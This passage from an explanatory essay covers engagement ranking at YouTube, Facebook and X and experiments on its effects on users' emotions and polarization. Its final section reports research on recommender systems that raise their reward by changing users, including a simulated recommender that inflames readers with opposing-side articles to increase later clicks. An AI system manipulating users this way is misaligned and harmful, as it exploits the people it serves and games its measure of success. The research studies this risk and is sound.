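These odds are close to the average watch time per showing, *T*/*N*, as long as few people click. Suppose YouTube shows a cooking lesson 1,000 times, and 50 people watch it for an average of four minutes. The odds are 200/950, or about 0.21, and the true average is 0.2 minutes. A misleading video, also shown 1,000 times, gets 150 clicks, three times as many, but each viewer watches for only 30 seconds. Its odds are 75/850, or about 0.09, less than half the cooking lesson's.

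The change dealt with one well-known trick, but a video can hold people's attention for a long time without being worth watching, like the six-part guide to fixing a tap. YouTube later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Goodrow wrote that only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Since most people never fill in the survey, YouTube trained a model to predict their answers. Like a chatbot's reward model, it predicts people's ratings, and it presumably has some of the same weaknesses when the ranker is heavily optimized against it.

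YouTube used the survey predictions alongside watch time. A system that Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google described in 2019 predicted both engagement, such as clicks and minutes watched, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Engineers tuned the weights that combined these predictions by hand.

### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive reading and viewing, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. Facebook was deliberately replacing one engagement measure with others. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, from leaked documents, that a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. If a comment is treated as a reply, post B outscores the puppy post by nearly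 the same margin on Facebook's scale as on Twitter's.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how Facebook added five reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) to the like button. In 2017, the company gave each reaction five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so the post must have made a greater emotional impression. That is probably true, but the impression may have been unwelcome.

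The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee who warned early on that the change could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Facebook's research later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic political content or low-quality news. Surveys also showed people disliked getting angry reactions on their posts, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

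Critics thought the coverage overemphasized anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that a headline about points for anger was misleading because all five emoji got the heavier weight. Reason magazine points out that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, and quotes a writer who concluded that love was about 25 times as important in deciding what appeared in feeds.

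Techdirt is right that Facebook's policy rewarded strong feeling in general, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Facebook set out to reward anger. The ratio of 25 is less convincing, because a ranking depends on differences between posts. If every post were equally likely to get a "love", billions of those clicks would have no effect on the order, but a rare reaction concentrated on a few posts can move them up a long way.

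The leaked documents also show that Facebook was slow to change how it weighted reactions. In 2019 staff proposed giving angry reactions less weight, but the company hesitated to treat one emotion differently from another. In 2020 it cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it cut "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. If that finding is right, the company had kept giving weight to angry reactions for about three years without gaining engagement from it.

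Other weights had much larger effects. Facebook wanted more people to broadcast live, so it multiplied the scores of live videos by up to 600. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, it capped the multiplier at 60. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* notes that scores had no upper limit, which weakened the penalties for suspect posts. For example, if a suspect post's score is halved from 1,000 to 500, it still ranks above an ordinary post with a score of 400.

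People who posted for a living also adjusted to the 2018 ranking change. Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal report in which a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Facebook denied that a ranking change could be the source of the world's divisions, and an engineering executive said that people will exploit any optimization in some ways. In 2020, the company stopped boosting political and health posts based on the comments and reshares it predicted they would set off further down the chain. According to an internal note, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend this to other subjects if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the measure the company had introduced to stand for people's well-being.

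### Rewarding a sequence of recommendations

The scoring formula scores a recommendation by what the user does with it, but the recommendation can also affect the rest of the visit. Suppose a viewer would watch a funny clip for six minutes and then have a 20 per cent chance of staying, or watch the first episode of a series for four minutes and have a 70 per cent chance of staying. If staying leads to ten more minutes on average, the clip yields an expected 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 8 minutes, and the episode 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11. A ranker that counts only the immediate viewing time ranks the clip first, whereas reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the total reward from a series of actions, favours the episode.

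Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described such a system for YouTube in 2019. It chose from millions of videos and had to learn mostly from records of what earlier recommenders had shown, which contained little information about videos those recommenders rarely showed. To correct for this, the training weighted each record by the new system's probability of choosing the video, divided by the old system's. If the old system chose a video 10 per cent of the time and the new one would choose it 20 per cent of the time, that record counted double.

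YouTube shows several videos at once, which called for another correction. A video needs only one place in the list, so there is little point in making a likely video even likelier. With *K* places and a probability *p* of choosing the video for any one of them, Chen and colleagues multiplied the training signal by

*K*(1 − *p*)^(*K*−1)

For a list of 16, this value is close to 16 for a video that the system almost never chooses, about 0.56 when *p*, the probability of choosing the video, is 20 per cent, and almost zero when *p* is 50 per cent. Training therefore stops raising the probability of one favourite and starts to raise the probability of other good candidates. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in 2019 that Chen had called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years. It raised views across the site by nearly 1 per cent.

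Another Google team, Eugene Ie and colleagues, proposed a simpler way of valuing a whole list, also in 2019:

value of list = Σ (chance that the user picks the item) × (long-term value of the item)

If a user would pick the clip 30 per cent of the time and the episode 20 per cent of the time, a list of the two is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 11 = 4.6 minutes. The method assumes that the user picks at most one item, and that only the item they pick affects what happens next. The calculation closely resembles the scoring formula, except that the system learns the long-term values from behaviour, whereas an engineer sets the formula's weights.

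Optimizing for engagement over a longer period makes some tricks, such as misleading thumbnails, less effective, because viewers who feel cheated may leave. But the reward is still engagement, so a system rewarded for long visits would learn to build something like Kleinberg and colleagues' feed Y, which held people for longer but was worth less to them. A longer horizon can also reward the system for changing people's tastes in ways that increase their later engagement.

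### X publishes its ranker

X (formerly Twitter) has published far more of its system in 2026 than in 2023. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release to 20 January, ten days after Musk promised new code every four weeks. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* found that this release still left unclear how the algorithm judged posts, and quotes Musk calling the algorithm "dumb". The documentation from May contains the scoring formula without its weights, which X published in August. The August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

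The predictions come from a version of the architecture behind xAI's Grok. X says it has removed every hand-made feature, so engineers no longer tell the model which properties of a post to look at. Engineers still choose the weights, and the table below shows some of those in the August code, as listed in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). The last column shows how likely an action has to be to move a post's score by 0.02 points.

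| Predicted action | Weight | Chance that moves the score by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reply | 5 | 1 in 250 |
| Following the author | 4 | 1 in 200 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 in 50 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 in 25 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | 1 in 1,560 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 1 in 2,160 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | 1 in 2,940 |
| Report | −234 | 1 in 11,700 |

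*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code, explains that the formula multiplies the report weight by the chance that this particular user will report the post. The formula never counts the reports that other people have made. Many people were therefore wrong to claim, after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5).

According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect how common each action is as well as how much X values it. Few people ever copy a link, so that prediction needs a large weight to have any effect. An outsider therefore can't infer X's values from the weights without also knowing how often people take each action. A mute has nearly twice the weight of a block, for example, but that may be because of how often people do each, not because X considers a mute worse.

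### Rules after the sum

The model scores each post separately, which lets X store the scores and reuse them if someone refreshes the feed within three minutes. It also means that a post's score doesn't depend on the posts around it, so ten furious posts in a row get the same scores as they would if they were spread throughout the feed.

Any balance has to come from rules that engineers add afterwards. On X, an author's first post in a batch keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 per cent and the one after that 43.75 per cent, down to a minimum of 25 per cent. Another rule penalizes posts that are too similar to one another. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It may move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place, so that the system can gather data on posts it would otherwise never show. The ranking keeps 50 of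 a few thousand candidates, and 35 of those reach the user.

In July 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced that X would show people's posts more often to accounts they follow and that follow them back. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* quotes the original explanation that missing data had filled reply sections with strangers and made them feel like a battleground. In August, a Stanford-led study reported that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. Bier replied that this was no longer true. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that X had known that people who replied angrily were shown more of it.

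Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Bier describing the remedy as a "15x boost" for friends' posts. The code has a smaller one. It adds 15 to the normal reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, and only for original posts by mutuals. The puppy and the reclining seats show what each change does:

| Weights and rules | Post A (puppy) | Post B (seats) |
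|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.1175 | 0.42 |
| X, August 2026, both authors followed but not mutuals | 0.075 | 0.165 |
| The same, but A's author is a mutual | 0.15 | 0.165 |
| The same, and B's author is a stranger | 0.15 | 0.124 |

Cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 narrows the gap but still ranks the argument first. The boost for mutuals nearly closes the gap, but the puppy post ranks first only once the discount for strangers also applies. If the friend had written the post about seats, the same boost would have raised its score to 0.615. The rule changes whose arguments people see, but X still doesn't distinguish angry replies from friendly ones in this part of the formula. Bier said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude but gave no data, and Engadget's reporter hadn't noticed any improvement.

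The negative weights may have more effect. If the user had even a 0.21 per cent higher chance of pressing "not interested" on B than on A, the two posts would tie under the plain August weights. But this works only if people press the button on posts they also feel compelled to answer, and someone in the middle of an argument may not press it, because they are interested in the argument.

X has since tried to deal with replies more directly. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reads a release from shortly after 24 November 2026 as containing labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A labelled post gets no points for predicted replies, so B, if labelled, would keep only the points from its likes. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was live because one switch isn't in the public code. The rule targets posts like "Comment YES if you love your mother", and a sincere insult to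 airline passengers might well not be labelled.

The same release shows how hard it is to follow the weights from outside. The weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, while the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty had therefore fallen slightly when measured in likes, from about 86 to about 79, but had grown relative to copying a link, whose weight was still 20.

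Nobody outside X can check whether the company runs exactly what it publishes, as several commenters on Slashdot complained. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in 2023 that the configuration, the trained models, and the way users and the algorithm affect each other matter most to outsiders. X has now published most of the configuration and, in May, a small trained model that anyone can run. Outsiders can learn how the full system and its users affect each other only through experiments.

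X has moved closer to its rivals by counting predicted viewing time when it ranks posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute was pleased that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore whether people paused over a post, because people also pause over trash that they would never share. The August 2026 code gives a post 0.004 points for each second of predicted viewing time, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk said in October that X was building models to predict viewing time better and to identify the posts that people read to the end. X hasn't explained how much weight these predictions will have relative to likes and replies.

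## Measuring what engagement ranking does to users

X's published weights show how it ranks posts, but not how the ranking affects users' feelings or politics. Researchers have tried to measure these effects by asking people to rate the posts in their feeds, paying them to switch the ranking on or off, and rearranging feeds in the browser before users see them.

These studies address three separate questions: what the ranking shows users, whether they want to see it, and whether it changes them. Answering one does little to answer the others, since a feed could be full of angry posts that users dislike but that don't change their opinions.

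### What Twitter's ranking selected

A user's feed may be angry only because they follow angry accounts. To separate the effect of ranking from that choice, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter's ranked feed with a *reverse-chronological* one, which shows the newest tweets from the accounts a user follows. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 American users.

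The users then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They judged what the author was feeling, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet had changed their own view of their political opponents. The table gives the difference in ratings between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

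| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
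| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed 63 per cent of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 70 per cent. These differences are clear, but the ranked feed still showed many calm tweets.

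Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey (happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety) when they read the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings and keep the ones that bring people back. The results for the tweets' content were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the tweets.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and people don't normally fill in a form about every tweet. The comparison may also understate the ranking's effects, because the ranking had already shaped the chronological feed. People often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and people who post learn what it ranks highly.

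### What readers said they wanted

Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, which by the standard of revealed preference means they preferred it. When Milli and colleagues asked, users said they liked the ranked tweets only very slightly more overall. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, and politics was also the subject where ranking added the most anger.

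An alternative to engagement ranking is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the about 20 tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those chosen by Twitter's ranking.

But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a reader's feed contains four tweets by allies attacking the other party, three by opponents attacking hers, and three civil ones. If she rejects only the attacks on her own party, the number of hostile tweets falls from seven to four, and all four attack people she dislikes. In the study, the new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. It did not make readers feel significantly better about their opponents than Twitter's ranking did.

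Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group, instead of at random, hostile content fell a great deal and the feed no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, about half of them selected by Twitter's ranking. A platform would have far more, perhaps including some civil ones from political opponents that readers would be glad to see.

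### How active readers move a ranking

A ranking can drift towards extreme material simply because people with strong views like and share more. To test this, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site for *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). On each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), participants saw ten articles about one event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. They picked one to read and said whether they would like or share it.

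In a preliminary round with 432 people, about half of those with strong views wanted to like or share the article they had clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of everyone else. Suppose 20 people with strong views click on one article and 20 moderates click on another. If only clicks count, at one point each, the articles tie at 20 points. If each like or share adds 100 points, and 50 per cent of the first group and 35 per cent of the second like or share their article, the first article gets 1,020 points and the second gets 720. The first article's lead then grows, because an article attracts about 9 per cent more clicks for every place it rises.

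The main experiment had 1,534 participants, whose choices changed the list of articles that later participants saw. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other added 100 points for a like or share and gave left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers separate lists, each based on their own group's activity. In the second version, left- and right-leaning readers clicked on the most extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often, mostly in place of centrist news. For right-leaning readers, far-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, while centrist articles fell from 2.4 to 5.5. Centrist readers' clicks hardly changed.

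The experiment can't show how much of this came from rewarding likes and shares, because the second version also introduced separate lists. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, the separate lists divided left and right more than the reward did. The number of participants also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each reader's choices affected the next reader's list, and each combination of topic and version had only three independent runs, too few for a statistical test that treats each run as one observation. The experiment also measured only which article people clicked on when they had to choose a political one, which may be unrelated to whether they changed their minds.

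### Turning the ranking off

To see whether ranking changes people, researchers have to alter some people's feeds and leave others alone. The largest such experiments took place around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting users from the normal ranking to a reverse-chronological feed for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, including the control group, which kept the normal ranking (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

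People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, positions on issues or *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

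Switching Facebook to a chronological feed removes both the reward for engagement and the ranking penalties for suspect posts. Losing those penalties may be why untrustworthy content increased. Guess and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing the whole ranking system, not just the reward for engagement. The same collaboration tested narrower changes on Facebook, such as removing reshared posts or showing less from like-minded sources, and these didn't detectably change affective polarization either.

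During the study, after the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess's team hadn't taken these changes into account. They showed that the changes had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, so readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. Guess's team replied that their paper had already warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

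That reply is fair, but a general warning is less useful to a reader than knowing that Facebook changed the ranking partway through. The criticism applies most directly to the finding about untrustworthy content. It also somewhat weakens the finding about attitudes, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranking.

Meta's role is another reason to interpret the findings cautiously. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the company said it had no authority to restrict the findings, but it was closely involved in choosing the questions, methods and design.

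### Turning it on

Most people in the 2020 experiments had been using ranked feeds for years, so the experiments could measure only the effect of turning ranking off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning it on as well as off, without X's help. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76 per cent of them had been using the ranked feed.

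For the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one had several effects:

| Outcome | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Have a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

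They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. An index of all the questions about policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Turning the ranking off did not reverse any of this. Among the 3,759 people who had been using the ranked feed, those who switched to the chronological one had much the same opinions seven weeks later as those who kept it. This group was three times as large, so the study would almost certainly have detected a change of 0.12 standard deviations.

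Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed people more posts by political activists, and those who had just switched to it started following conservative activists in particular. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who later turned the ranking off would keep seeing posts from these accounts. If the same thing happens on Facebook, Guess and colleagues' experiment started years too late to measure the ranking's main effect.

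Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. The experiment randomly assigned people's new feed but not their old one, and people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from those who keep the default. The results held up after adjustments for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but these did not include, for example, how much people like to be in control.

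It's also unclear how much of the conservative shift comes from rewarding engagement. Posts in the ranked feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, so the ranking favoured popular posts. But X's ranking also had other rules at the time, including the boost for paying subscribers, and the experiment tested them all together. The share of posts from news organizations fell from 27 to 11 per cent, while the share from conservative accounts rose from 15 to 17 per cent and the share from liberal accounts barely changed. Another platform, or X under another owner, might shift opinions in a different direction or not at all.

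Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization (how much people dislike the other party), although people did change their minds about news stories.

### Moving hostile posts

Affective polarization did change when researchers targeted particular posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), using a browser extension that intercepted people's X feeds and reordered them in about three seconds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four counted as hostile. Before the intervention, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

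The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. In one part of the experiment, with 727 people, it then pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that suited the reader's own politics. Afterwards, everyone rated how warmly they felt towards people in the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

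| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in warmth with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison makes a small effect sound large, and the estimate is rough. The plausible range for the first figure is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Oddly, adding 23 per cent more hostile posts had about as much effect as removing 91 per cent of them. Posts that attack the other side on the reader's behalf may have an especially strong effect, or the two estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

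Participants reported their anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed. When the researchers asked about emotions again after the experiment, they found no significant difference, so the bad mood seems to have passed quickly. Few participants can have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted, since 74 per cent noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that hadn't happened.

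It is less clear whether a calmer feed reduces engagement. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X. In the preprint, hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts overall got more than nonpolitical ones.

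### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique in a much longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, from before the 2024 election until after the inauguration. Two alternatives moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up the feed, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. Another replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Of the remaining two, one added posts that contradicted political stereotypes and the other added news from 95 credible outlets.

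Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party, which not everyone will consider an improvement. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

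The evidence for the main result is modest. Stray and colleagues had chosen ten outcomes in advance, and the effect on polarization was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the ten outcomes were unrelated and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 40 per cent. Estimated polarization was lower under all five alternatives, but they shared a control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be.

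The effects on time spent were mixed. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The team doesn't know why. X's formula at the time mostly rewarded actions such as replies and likes, so its ranking may never have maximized time on the site.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The declines were largest for the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests this happened because the team hadn't tested the feeds on users beforehand, or because news about the other party is somewhat depressing. The feed that promoted kindness and demoted outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant decline in users' experience. Adding news reduced polarization by a similar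 amount, 0.044 standard deviations, but made users' experience worse.

### Changing a feed's mood

In January 2012, Facebook tested making feeds more cheerful, which was not the aim of any of these experiments. It changed the emotional tone of 689,003 people's feeds for a week without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. Hancock later worked with Piccardi on the X experiment.

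The researchers measured emotion by counting words with a program called LIWC, which has lists of positive and negative words. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from the positive list. For some users, each positive post from a friend had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden when they loaded the feed. For others, the same applied to negative posts. Control groups had a comparable share of posts hidden at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

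| Posts withheld | Positive words per 1,000 written | Negative words per 1,000 written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Negative | +0.6 | −0.7 |

People's writing moved in the same direction as their feeds, but by at most 0.02 standard deviations. If word use followed a bell curve, a random person who saw fewer positive posts would have used fewer positive words than a random person in the control group 50.6 per cent of the time. Kramer and colleagues argued that even effects this small mattered at Facebook's scale, where they could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

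The result is also weaker evidence about feelings than the study's term, "emotional contagion", suggests. A program that counts words can mistake "I am not happy" for a happy post. People may also change what they write without feeling any different, for example by holding off on posting holiday photographs when their feed is full of bad news. Piccardi and colleagues found larger effects on emotion by asking people directly, though the posts they moved were political attacks rather than friends' posts about ordinary good and bad days.

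The experiment suggests that a company that hid sad posts would improve users' mood very little, at least within a week. It would also hide a friend's bereavement from the people most likely to offer help, a harm that a word count doesn't measure.

The paper is better known for the dispute over consent. The researchers said that users had agreed to such research by accepting Facebook's data use policy, which hardly anyone reads and which, according to press reports, didn't mention research until some months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal, *PNAS*, then published an expression of concern that the study may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out, though it noted that Facebook,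 as a private company, was not obliged to follow the usual rules.

Defenders of the study, including the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, pointed out that Facebook regularly changes everyone's feed without asking. It seems strange to object when a company tests a change on a random sample and publishes the results, but not when it imposes the same change on everyone and learns nothing. That argument partly answers the outrage, but it could equally be a reason to ask for consent more often. Facebook also deliberately tried to make some people's feeds more negative, which is hard to describe as routine product testing.

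The later experiments all used people who had agreed to take part. This is fairer, but people willing to install a researcher's browser extension, or to stay on an assigned feed for money, may not be typical users.

### Why the findings differ

The experiments' findings conflict less than their headlines suggest. The 2020 Facebook study could reliably detect changes in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues found a significant reduction of 0.027 standard deviations. One team could therefore report no effect and the other a reduction even if the true effects were the same size.

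The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed still includes hostile posts from a person's friends and the accounts they follow, and on Facebook it included more political content than before. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts and left the rest of the ranking unchanged, so it isn't surprising that their change did more to improve people's views of the other party.

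Results also depend on which attitudes a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found shifts in views on Trump and Ukraine but none in affective polarization. Feelings about a party probably build up over decades, while many people may not have had a firm view of Zelensky in July 2023. A study that measures only feelings about parties could miss real changes of opinion. These attitudes are all self-reported, as was most of the evidence in Gauthier and colleagues' study that people had kept to their assigned feeds.

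Most of the experiments changed only a small part of what participants saw. The browser extensions worked on computers, while most people scroll on their phones. Someone in the chronological group on Facebook could still open Twitter or watch cable news. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform made such changes for everyone, partly because people who become less hostile also share hostile material less often. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it, and effects on a few thousand volunteers can also shrink when a company applies a change to the general public.

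Experiments that compare ranked and chronological feeds can miss the effect of ranking on people who post, which may be their most important omission. For example, a Polish party's team blamed Facebook's 2018 ranking change for making the party's posts more negative. Suppose the team was right, and researchers had then given half of the party's followers a chronological feed. Both halves would have had feeds drawn from the same posts, most of them negative. If both felt the same about the party's opponents, the researchers would have reported that ranking had no effect, even though it had made the posts more negative.

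Adding more participants wouldn't solve this, because the control group always reads what people have written for the existing ranking. A platform would have to change the feed for everyone in some countries or regions and not in others, and keep the change in place long enough for politicians, journalists and others seeking an audience to notice it.

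## When the system learns to change the user

A thumbs-up depends on both the answer and the person reading it. A chatbot that gets more thumbs-ups may be giving better answers, or it may have made its users easier to please or kept them from finding out what went wrong. A more accurate measure of satisfaction wouldn't prevent this, because a user who has changed may be truly satisfied.

### Making users easier to predict

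*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that its developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. For example, moderate readers may leave a site that shows inflammatory stories, and those who stay may become more interested in such stories.

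If training gives a system credit only for the next click, the system gets no reward for a change that brings more clicks next month. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to make such a change *hidden*, and they show that a different training procedure can reveal it. In their test, a program plays each round of a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now but adds a full point in the next round, so constant cooperation averages 0 points a round and constant defection averages −0.5. Programs that learned only from the current round's points defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Many of these programs learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from the current round's points.

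On a simulated news site, the same selection step made predictions more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Some change was inevitable because seeing a topic always increased a simulated reader's interest in it. Companies do something similar when they run several versions of a feed for a month and keep the most successful. Even if each version learned only from immediate clicks, the one they keep may have succeeded by changing its users.

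Krueger and colleagues tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

### Feeds that reshape simulated readers

Reinforcement learning over a whole visit gives the system credit for later clicks, so it has an explicit incentive to change the user's preferences. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define a recommender as exploiting *user tampering* if it makes choices that it would not have learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

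In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender showed each user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. They based this rule, in simplified form, on studies of real social media users.

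The recommender first inferred each user's political side. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the session, and left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. This strategy can produce more clicks overall. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user. Ten right-wing articles would get only one click, but if they raised the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75 per cent, the next 20 articles would get 15, for a total of 16.

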